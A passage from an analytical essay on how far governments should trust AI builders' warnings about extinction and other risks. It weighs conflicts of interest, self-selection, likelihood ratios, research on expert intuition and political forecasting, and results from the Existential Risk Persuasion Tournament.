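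Kapoor and Narayanan have also narrowed their argument about slow adoption. In May 2026, they used it in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, against Amodei's forecast of heavy office job losses, which they think is unlikely to come true. But they accept that attackers can do damage without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to discount what builders say about jobs, but a much weaker one to discount their warnings about cyberattacks. Kapoor and Narayanan say the risk from cyberattacks depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. Technical knowledge is useful for judging at least the first of these.

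### Whether the makers know best

Jacob Coxon, whose warning alarmed Congress in September 2026, had spent three years working on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that his post had more than 150 million views within about two days. An article in Prospect complained that hardly anyone had examined where such claims came from, and that people assumed "since these are the people making the technology, surely they know best".

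Coxon wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. As a former colleague, he is a good witness to what they believe. Newport reports in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, confirmed the claim and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. But having worked on pre-training is much weaker evidence about whether the belief is true. Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was only months away from runaway self-improvement. The story is weak evidence because he doesn't name the engineer, but it shows how an insider can be both sincere and wrong.

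The critics in Prospect also object that AI builders make confident claims about fields outside their own. According to the article, Stuart Russell's claim that humans are "just next-word predictors too" when they speak would surprise linguists and cognitive scientists, and very few cognitive scientists share Hinton's suspicion that today's AI is conscious. The linguist Emily Bender objects to "how expertise is being constructed" in news coverage that treats industry insiders credulously and labels critics as sceptics. She wants the debate to include many more kinds of expertise.

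That is a good reason to invite linguists when the question is about language or the mind. But Nanda's question applies to them too, because a distinguished career in linguistics is no better than one in machine learning as evidence that someone can predict what Anthropic or the Chinese government will do.

### Whether listeners have a better option

Nanda asks people to consider what evidence they have that someone is good at strategy in particular. One reader replied that most people have no realistic alternative to deference. The reader argued that even other researchers can't reliably tell who the good strategists are, so a researcher's authority is probably the best guide a layperson has. This may be true of a student at a conference, but a Senate committee has staff and can call economists, diplomats and forecasters as well as AI researchers.

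A second reader answered that if every adviser turns out to be less reliable than you thought, you may still listen to the same people, but you should be less certain of what you conclude. A senator who accepted this might still invite Hinton first, but prefer measures that Congress could easily undo.

Another reader doubted that audiences confuse the two skills, pointing out that people ask film stars and athletes about world politics though nobody thinks acting is a kind of diplomacy. The reader thought Nanda's listeners recognise his high status and want inside information and contact with an important person. If status does play a large part, explaining the difference between the skills won't change much. But the same reader admitted attending one of Nanda's sessions because Nanda had been an outstanding mathematics student at Cambridge, and "smart people are correct about lots of things",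 which is almost the same inference Nanda criticises. Another reader predicted that some people would take Nanda's modesty as further evidence of good judgement, and Nanda agreed that this was a problem.

A reader who works on AI policy accepted the main argument but thought it depended on the type of research. Interpretability gives such quick feedback that it may be unusually bad preparation for strategy. People who study political science or the social effects of AI work for years without clear answers, and the reader thought this trained them better. It might, but it could also train them to sound convincing without ever finding out whether they are right. Nanda asked how the reader could tell who was good in such fields. The reader suggested political influence, among other signs, and Nanda answered that many influential politicians had been incompetent in other ways. The reader had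 named Francis Fukuyama as an example of strategic skill, but also cited his "end of history" prediction as one that people can judge only in hindsight.

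## Whether money, position and self-selection distort builders' advice

Nanda asked whether a research record shows good strategic judgement, but an adviser with excellent judgement can still mislead a government if one answer would make the adviser richer. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, opposes slowing AI down. Hinton said in NDTV's *Trump Doesn't Understand AI, Says Godfather Of AI* that Huang has "a large financial interest" in continued progress because "he wants to sell more chips".

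Money could bias builders' advice, but so could the beliefs that led them to work on AI and the opinions they pick up from colleagues.

### Which way each bias pushes

Financial interest can push an adviser in several directions. Company heads may exaggerate what AI can do, because investors and customers pay more for a powerful product. They may also play down its dangers to avoid lawsuits and strict rules, or ask for rules that their rivals can't afford to follow. A safety test that costs $50 million a year would take 0.1 percent of a company's revenue if it brings in $50 billion, but half if it brings in $100 million. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. A 2025 paper in AI & Society, summarised on Longterm Wiki, argues that AI safety rules are particularly vulnerable to it.

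Because of self-selection, members of a group may think differently from outsiders even before they join. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to found a company to build it, and neither does someone who thinks nobody could control it. So most founders expect powerful AI soon and believe they can handle it. According to a Fortune article quoted by Astral Codex Ten, the people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic all believed in scaling and thought the models needed strong guardrails. Their agreement is weak evidence for either view, since people who disagreed would probably not have joined.

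Self-selection also happens in the field as a whole. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 researchers. Fewer than 1 percent thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 percent of the British public in an earlier poll. Researchers may know more about the benefits, but people who expected none were also unlikely to choose the career.

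Self-selection can also make a group more pessimistic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, surveyed before it began, gave a median probability of about 50 percent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. AI researchers' median answer to a very similar question in 2023 was 5 percent.

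Social influence pulls people towards their colleagues' beliefs, so it can make them more or less alarmed about AI. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Coxon described different cultures at his former employers. At OpenAI, he wrote, many people "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while at Anthropic they understand the stakes but "are locked in a race to get there first". Staff at both companies profit from AI, so money doesn't easily explain the difference. Social influence might explain it, but so might self-selection, since worried people may prefer to join Anthropic.

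Social ties can also affect what people are willing to say. *What just happened?*, an essay about people who work on alignment, says they rarely criticised AI companies until recently. Agreement between colleagues is weaker evidence than agreement between people who formed their views independently, so Hubinger's support for Coxon's warning counts for less than the same support from someone who had never worked at Anthropic.

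### Are the warnings marketing?

Some people suspect that AI companies warn about extinction to make money. According to NDTV, Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 American housing crash, has suggested that AI leaders may want an excuse for progress that has slowed, or may want to raise their companies' valuations before selling shares to the public. The second motive makes some sense, because investors who believe that a company's next model could overpower humanity may also believe that it could do most office work.

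Other critics say the warnings distract people from harms that AI already causes. Prospect quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London and a co-author of the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, who argues that regulators who build rules around "a future fantasy" lose sight of where the real power lies. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. They also cite sociological research suggesting that the people closest to a technology are usually less certain about it than people one step away, which makes very confident warnings from insiders look odd.

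In October 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that these stories about the companies' motives are "clearly false". He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". He also pointed to employees who risked or gave up large sums to speak out.

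### Concern outside the companies

Alexander's evidence about outside experts comes mainly from a survey of people who had presented papers at major AI conferences. The research group AI Impacts ran it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Alexander reports that over half of the respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a similar disaster. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18 percent from 1,489 answers, which fits his account. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, had already reported similar concern in the 2023 edition, where between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, depending on how the question was worded.

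Alexander describes the respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation. The median for the whole sample limits how unconcerned the academics can be, though it can't show that they agree with company researchers. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77 percent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. If the AI Impacts sample had the same mix, and all of the other 23 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of disaster, then 27 of every 77 academics, or 35 percent, must also have given that answer for it to reach half the sample.

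Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and worried researchers may have been keener to take part. If they were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, and half of the respondents were worried, then only a third of all researchers would be. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 edition, would be surprised by an effect that large, because the organisers had presented the survey as being about AI progress.

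Extinction isn't most researchers' main worry about AI, even though many of them take it seriously. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3 percent named existential risk, compared with 7 percent who named jobs and 9 percent who named misinformation. A researcher can think there is a 10 percent chance of extinction and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 55 percent said that concerns about AI's future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of the research, although 70 percent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

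Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" goes further than this evidence. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and AI companies for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive progress. Self-selection or the companies' private knowledge could explain that difference.

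Some people outside AI research are worried too. Most of the national security experts surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI. But the Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, so this evidence also comes from people with a position to defend.

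### Early warnings and costly departures

Alexander has stronger evidence about the leaders' early views, because he can date them. Astral Codex Ten notes that Amodei took part in a debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. In 2014 Elon Musk, who now also runs an AI company, called AI "our biggest existential threat". In February 2015, ten months before starting OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and that governments should regulate it. None of them could have invented the danger to sell products they didn't yet have.

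But sincere people can still profit from what they believe. A company head who has feared AI since 2013 can choose when to say so and which rules to propose, and may sincerely prefer rules that hurt rivals. In June 2015, Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime there will be great companies", though some people take this as a joke. The early statements therefore show that the leaders did not make up their fears, but not that they don't use those fears to their advantage. They are also good evidence of self-selection, because these men founded companies to build AI even though they thought it might be catastrophic.

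Whether a plot to frighten people would be as foolish as Alexander says depends on how governments react. A warning that led Congress to ban a company's next model would hurt the company far more than the publicity helped it. But NDTV reports that President Trump has called fears about AI "a hoax" and said the companies will regulate themselves. While that lasts, a company can warn about extinction without much risk of strict rules.

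The employees who left had less to gain. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he quit in 2024, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Coxon left Anthropic before he fully owned his equity. Hinton quit his job at Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Alexander lists him among the experts with no ties to a major AI company, but he is better classed as a former insider.

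People who leave AI companies can acquire new incentives. Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit that warns about AI, and such organisations depend on donors who take the danger seriously. Departures are also weak evidence of how common a view is, because nobody reports on the employees who are content to stay. The nonprofit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies, several of whom spoke openly about extinction. SMARTmania notes that Palisade found them through its own contacts, that people from safety teams were overrepresented, and that Palisade acknowledges the sample isn't representative.

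Coxon claims that the companies' public statements are biased in the other direction. He wrote in a post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that many executives choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that he also said OpenAI and Anthropic play down the potential power of what they are building. Outsiders can't check these private remarks, but executives who want customers to trust their products have a reason to keep their worst fears out of the press.

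### How much an interest should count

A likelihood ratio can also measure the weight of a single statement. It is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if it were true, divided by the probability that he would make it if it were false. Suppose, as an invented example, that the head of a chip company tells a senator there is no need to slow AI down. He would say so 95 percent of the time if it were true, and 80 percent of the time if it were false, because he sells more chips if nobody slows down. The ratio is 95/80, or about 1.2. A senator who had thought the statement 50 percent likely to be true should now think it about 54 percent likely.

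A chip seller's statement that AI will not slow down is weak evidence, but it still slightly supports his claim. His interest in selling chips would count against the claim only if he were more likely to make it when it was false than when it was true. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from his statement that AI will slow down.

Suppose the same man says that AI must slow down. On the same figures, he would say this 20 percent of the time if it were true and 5 percent of the time if it were false. The ratio is 4, so the senator's confidence should rise from 50 to 80 percent. He knows no more than before, but this statement could cost him money, so greed can't explain why he made it.

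These figures hold only if he can tell whether slowing down is necessary. If he can't, he is equally likely to call for a slowdown whether or not one is needed, and the ratio is 1 however much he stands to lose by making the statement. Coxon's lost equity likewise shows only that he is sincere.

Disclosing an interest lets listeners adjust for it. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, whom Palisade interviewed, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. Self-selection and social influence are harder to disclose, since people may not notice how either has shaped their views.

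### A warning and a reassurance

Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said this was his personal view. His interests are mixed. The claim could bring strict rules on Anthropic, but it also makes the company's technology sound powerful, and his team's work matters more if the danger is great. His position also doesn't help him much in estimating the probability. Hinton called 10 percent "not an unreasonable estimate" but said that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

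Hubinger also admitted that researchers have no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and are not clearly on track to find one. This is the most credible part of his warning, because it reflects badly on his company and his own team, and he is well placed to know whether such a plan exists. He later added that the risk from today's models is low. Anthropic sells those models, so a senator should want outside testers to confirm that claim.

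LeCun's reassurance that AI won't wipe out humanity should also be given less weight. He runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Astral Codex Ten, and strict rules could hold it back. His view that large language models are a dead end also helps him promote his own alternative. These interests don't make him wrong, and listeners can judge some of his claims without trusting him. For instance, independent engineers could check whether better test environments would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

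Other people's reassuring arguments are easier to check than LeCun's general confidence. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, argues that an AI system's design for a deadly virus would probably fail, because making one requires the right steps in the right order at the right temperature. A virologist with no stake in AI could tell a senator whether that is correct, although the argument doesn't cover other routes to extinction, such as cyberattacks.

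## Whether skill in one field carries over to another

An adviser can be sincere, have no money at stake and still feel sure of something he has had no chance to learn. Psychologists have long argued about when to trust the confident judgement of an experienced person. In 2009 two of them, Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, published a joint answer, though they had expected to disagree. Klein had spent years studying fire commanders and admired how they sensed that a building was about to collapse. Kahneman was more suspicious of experts, including himself. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell who would do well, but the training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

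Kahneman and Klein conclude in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that intuition becomes reliable only when the environment is regular enough to contain clues to what will happen next and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests come back positive, because infections cause early signs and the nurses have seen many sick babies. People who pick shares get plenty of practice but have no such signs to learn, since any public clue to a share's future price would already have changed the price.

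Someone's confidence in a judgement is a poor guide to whether it reflects skill, because a skilled judgement and a mistaken hunch feel much the same to the person who has them.

### From training models to advising governments

Training a model nearly meets both conditions. The loss falls along a regular curve, and a researcher who changes something in a small model can often see the effect within hours or days. Nanda thinks strategists lack this kind of feedback. But the largest training runs take months and cost too much to repeat, so even senior researchers have had few chances to learn from them.

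Capability forecasting meets the conditions less well. A model's loss follows a regular pattern, but Amodei compared predicting when particular abilities will arrive to predicting the weather on a particular day. Forecasters also have to wait until the predicted date to learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts how the next few models will score on a test can check the results several times a year, whereas Legg has been waiting since 2009 to learn whether he was right about human-level AI.

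Conditions for learning from experience are even worse in most AI policy. No country has halted the training of advanced models and later resumed it, so nobody has practised that decision. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein recall an early twentieth-century physician who was proud of his ability to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected the patients himself. Similarly, the head of an AI company who is convinced that no rival will ever slow down, and who speeds up as a result, may help make the forecast come true and then count it as a success.

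Some parts of policy are regular enough to learn. An aide who has counted votes in Congress for twenty years may have excellent intuitions about whether a bill will pass. But professionals are often skilled at some parts of their work and not others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise" and think is normal. Auditors are good at checking what customers owe a company but less good at sensing fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily see where the skill ends. So a researcher who soundly explains to a senator how models learn may move on to China's intentions without either of them noticing that he is now guessing.

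These conditions apply to intuition, but an adviser on AI policy can also take time to gather data and think. Other researchers have measured how well people forecast when they deliberate more.

### Political experts and newspaper readers

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the longest such test in 2005, in his book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years and analysed more than 82,000 of their predictions, some inside their fields and some outside. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that Tetlock might ask whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or grow stronger at the next election. The expert rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10.

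The average expert did barely better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple rules that always predicted more of the same. Knowledge helped at first, and Berkeley undergraduates who had only short briefings were clearly less accurate than the experts. But additional knowledge soon stopped helping. In a passage Menand quotes in *Everybody's an Expert*, Tetlock wrote that there was no reason to think distinguished political scientists and economists read new situations any better than journalists or attentive readers of the *New York Times*.

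This fits Nanda's view that a strategist needs knowledge up to a threshold and gains little from knowing more. It also weakens the case for preferring other experts to AI builders. If political scientists barely beat newspaper readers at political forecasting, a well-read machine-learning researcher may predict Beijing's next moves almost as well as a political scientist would.

The averages hid a difference between two groups of experts. One group predicted worse than chance, while the other did better than chance and sometimes better than the simple rules. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* notes that neither qualifications nor access to classified information distinguished the two groups. This weakens the case for trusting AI builders mainly because of their private knowledge, although unpublished test results may be more useful for predicting the next model than secret diplomatic cables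 are for predicting elections.

Thinking style did separate the groups. Tetlock took his names for two styles from an essay by Isaiah Berlin, in which the fox knows many small things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, reports that the open-minded, self-critical foxes consistently beat the hedgehogs, who predicted too much change. The people who bet their careers on scaling behaved rather like hedgehogs, since they held on to one big idea for years while colleagues doubted it. That stubbornness could help a scientist make a discovery but hurt their forecasts about Congress. Tetlock didn't test AI scientists, so this is only a guess.

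Tetlock also found that experts in demand were more overconfident than their less prominent colleagues, and the World Bank's *(Not) predicting the future* quotes Menand's stronger claim that better-known experts forecast less accurately. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that an expert who wants media attention should not be diffident, which suggests that producers choose people who are already confident. Appearing on television probably doesn't make people worse at forecasting.

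He also gave an example of how overconfidence can worsen a forecaster's score. Before the 2016 American election, the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70 percent chance of winning, and the most overconfident gave her 95 to 98 percent. When she lost, a forecast of 70 percent received a Brier score of 0.49, and a forecast of 95 percent received 0.90. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored better than both, at 0.25.

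Tetlock doesn't conclude that governments should stop listening to experts. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he said that people who used his book to dismiss expert opinion about Brexit had misread it in a somewhat dangerous way. In the Wharton interview, he said political experts are very good at asking insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options. A senator can use those questions, scenarios and options without relying on the expert's probabilities.

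### Predicting what rivals will do

A large part of AI strategy is predicting what people in a conflict will decide, such as whether a rival company will match a pause. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong (2007), in *The Ombudsman*, gave people descriptions of eight real conflicts and asked them to predict the decisions the parties made. Experts were right in 32 percent of 106 forecasts and novices in 29 percent of 169. Guessing would have been right 28 percent of the time. Experts with long experience did no better than those with less.

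The study included so few forecasts that it could have missed a true expert advantage of ten percentage points. But a follow-up had a similar result. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* reports that Green and Armstrong asked people to think through the parties' roles before predicting. Naval postgraduate students, who served as the experts, were right 31 percent of the time, and second-year organisational behaviour students were right 33 percent of the time.

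The experts in these studies worked from written descriptions and had never met the people involved. Altman and Amodei used to work together and have competed for years. Knowing a rival personally could make a company head much better than Green and Armstrong's experts at predicting what that rival will do, though it would help less in predicting a foreign government.

### What accurate forecasters have in common

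Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers later led the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed 743 forecasters over two years. The agency set 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by April 2012, and left them open for an average of 109 days. The forecasters all had university degrees and answered an average of 121 questions each. They saw their updated scores whenever a question closed.

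These forecasters did much better than chance. The tournament added up the squared errors for every possible answer, so its Brier scores ran from 0 to 2. Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.53, and the average forecaster scored 0.30.

The skill also lasted throughout the tournament. Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions, and the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart on the rest. People who did well on one region or type of question tended to do well on others, so forecasting skill carries over between subjects, at least within politics and economics. Kahneman and Klein had called accurate long-term political forecasting impossible, but these questions covered months, and the forecasters got regular feedback, which most experts never get.

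Mellers and colleagues then looked for what the accurate forecasters had in common. In the table, a correlation of 0 means no relation with accuracy, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Trait or circumstance | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Revising forecasts often | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Spending longer before answering | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
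| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

Of these items, intelligence is the closest to technical talent. If intelligence and accuracy both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.22 means that someone in the top tenth for intelligence has about an 18 percent chance of also being in the top tenth for accuracy. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2. It might be higher in the general public, because the forecasters were a clever group who did almost as well as MIT students on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers. But the people who advise Congress on AI are mostly clever too, so the figure for a clever group is probably more useful.

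The advantage also shrank with practice. The correlation between scores on a pattern-spotting test and forecasting accuracy was 0.22 for the first 50 forecasting questions and 0.10 for the last 50. The less gifted forecasters may have caught up as they learned from their accuracy scores. If so, a brilliant researcher new to policy would have an edge over other newcomers but a smaller one over people who had spent years making and checking policy forecasts.

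The figure for revising forecasts partly reflects timing, because someone who returns to a question shortly before it closes has seen more news. When Mellers and colleagues counted only first forecasts, the effect disappeared. Revising still helps an adviser who keeps working on a question, but a scientist who testifies once and goes back to the laboratory doesn't get that benefit.

### When the best salesperson becomes the manager

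Forecasting studies rarely follow people who excel at one job into a different one. In *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), the economists Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue followed salespeople who became managers. The Peter Principle is the half-serious rule that organisations promote people until they reach a job they can't do. The economists used sales records from 131 firms and judged new managers by how their subordinates' sales changed.

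Firms preferred to promote their best salespeople. Among the people they promoted, however, those who had previously sold twice as much had subordinates who each sold about 7.5 percent less. Employees who had often shared sales with colleagues made better managers, but firms gave little weight to this experience when deciding whom to promote.

Benson, Li and Shue's result is good evidence that firms rely too heavily on sales figures when choosing managers, but weak evidence that skill at selling itself makes people worse at managing. They could observe managers only after the firms had chosen them. Brilliant sellers could win promotion without any gift for management, but mediocre sellers usually needed some other sign of promise, so the mediocre sellers who became managers were an unusually promising group.

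### How fame distorts the comparison

The public may choose its advisers on AI in a similar way. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 1,000 are technically excellent and 100 are good strategists. The traits are independent, so 10 people have both. Everyone with at least one trait becomes prominent, which makes 190 prominent people.

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, 100 are technically excellent, and people are prominent if they are either technically excellent or good strategists. Ten percent of the technically excellent people are good strategists, and so are 10 percent of the other 900, so technical excellence makes no difference to strategic skill. But someone who knew only the prominent people would see 100 who are technically excellent, of whom 10 are good strategists, and 90 others who are all good strategists. They would conclude that technical excellence harms strategic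 judgement. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

Selection can even hide a real benefit of technical skill. Suppose 20 people have both traits instead of 10. Technically excellent people are then more than twice as likely as others to be good strategists (20 percent against about 9 percent). Yet among the 180 prominent people, only 20 percent of the technically excellent are good strategists, against 100 percent of the rest. So a weak or negative correlation among famous people doesn't show that technical skill is useless for strategy. The difference a critic sees between celebrated AI researchers and celebrated diplomats may come from how each group became famous.

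People also become famous for other reasons, such as wealth or charm. If the first example included another 90 prominent people with neither trait, only half of those without technical excellence would be good strategists. This would reduce the distortion, but a large gap would remain.

The distorted figure misleads a university that wants to know whether technical training improves judgement, but it is the right one for a senator who chooses only among famous people. In the original example, a senator looking for strategic skill should invite someone without a technical record, since that person must have become prominent through strategy. In real life, the senator would have to find out why each person is famous. A Turing Award is enough to explain a scientist's fame, so the fame is no further evidence of a talent for strategy.

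### Coaches, racing teams and hospitals

Amanda Goodall, who studies leadership, has found several fields in which people who were good at the core work also made better leaders. In *Why Do Leaders Matter?* (2011), she and the economists Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald used data from about 15,000 professional basketball games and found that former star players made the best coaches.

The way clubs hire coaches would tend to hide any benefit of having played well, because a club might hire a star for his name but would hire an unknown only for his coaching. Former stars still did better as coaches, so the true benefit could be larger than it appears. But stars may also attract offers from better teams, which would exaggerate the benefit. Goodall, Kahn and Oswald tried to allow for this by taking each team's payroll into account.

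Goodall and Ganna Pogrebna found a similar pattern in motor racing. *Expert Leaders in a Fast-Moving Environment* (2015) covers Formula 1 from 1950 to 2011. The most successful team principals were more likely to have started out as drivers or mechanics than as managers or engineers. Engineers presumably know more than drivers about the science of a racing car, so technical knowledge alone doesn't explain the result. Experience of racing may have been more useful.

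In *Physician-Leaders and Hospital Performance* (2011), Goodall studied the careers of the chief executives of the 100 top-ranked American hospitals in each of three specialties: cancer, digestive disorders and heart care. Hospitals run by doctors had quality scores about 25 percent higher than those run by other managers. She warned that this does not prove doctors make better chief executives. Excellent hospitals may find it easier to recruit doctors as leaders, and the ranking left out hospitals that had done badly.

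Together these studies are good evidence that skill can carry over from doing a job to leading the people who do it. Goodall thinks this is because such leaders know what good work looks like, choose better staff and have their respect. These advantages would help Hassabis run Google DeepMind, but they wouldn't help Hinton much in front of a Senate committee, because he doesn't choose the senators or manage the officials who would carry out a slowdown. Unlike Hinton, a coach also works under the rules he played by and finds out within days whether his plan succeeded.

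Some policy work is closer to Goodall's cases. A government agency that tests AI models has to hire testers and recognise careless testing, so someone who has built models might run it better than a career official. The head of an AI company may also understand the pressures on rival companies the way a former player understands an opposing team.

The comparison can also favour people outside AI. Much of the core work in an international agreement to limit AI development is negotiating terms and catching violators. If experience of the core work is what counts, Goodall's results are a reason to put diplomats and weapons inspectors in charge, with AI researchers advising them on which violations a test could detect.

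## How AI researchers as a group have done at forecasting AI

Several organisations have collected forecasts about AI, many of them from people who study it, and compared them with what happened. These comparisons test AI researchers' foresight more directly than studies of salespeople, coaches and political experts, which apply only by analogy.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 domain experts a total of 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions covered the next two or three years, while others asked about human extinction by 2100. Participants could win prizes for accurate forecasts and for arguments that persuaded others.

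The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the answers to the 38 questions that had them by mid-2025. On four tests, AI did much better than most participants expected. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to each result.

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
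| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups thought these results unlikely, but the experts gave them two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. If these had been four yes-or-no questions, the experts' probabilities would have had a Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time.

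AI advanced quickly on all four tests, so anyone who expected technology to advance quickly would have done well on them, whether or not their reasons were good. The climate questions suggest that the experts did tend to expect fast progress. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

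Self-selection may lead experts to expect too much of the technologies they study. If so, their AI forecasts were more accurate than other people's partly by luck, because AI happened to beat expectations.

The experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the most accurate group of participants and the least accurate was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the level of the bottom 3 percent of participants. A senator would therefore have gained a lot by consulting either group instead of the public, but almost nothing by choosing the experts over the superforecasters.

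Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the recent trend. Political experts had also done worse than similar rules in Tetlock's earlier study. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have done badly on the AI tests, where scores rose steeply.

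Combining forecasts helped much more than choosing between the two groups. The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, although it didn't beat the rule that continued the trend. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the median was more accurate than about 84 percent of individuals. A committee that asks many advisers separately and takes the median answer should therefore do better than one that relies on a single eminent adviser, unless that adviser is in the top sixth for accuracy.

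The XPT's experts weren't necessarily people who build AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster and "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning". He met only a small fraction of the participants, but got the impression that the organisers had chosen people with a respectable publication about catastrophic risks from AI, nuclear weapons, climate change or biology. The XPT may therefore reveal more about people who study the dangers of AI than about researchers like Hinton and LeCun.

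### Short-run accuracy and views on extinction

A senator might hope to use the short-run results to decide whom to believe about extinction. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median domain expert gave about 3 percent. In XPT, extinction meant any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments.

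The resolved questions haven't settled the dispute either. When the Forecasting Research Institute divided the participants into four groups by accuracy, the most accurate quarter held no distinctive view of long-run risk. Accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about any of the risks.

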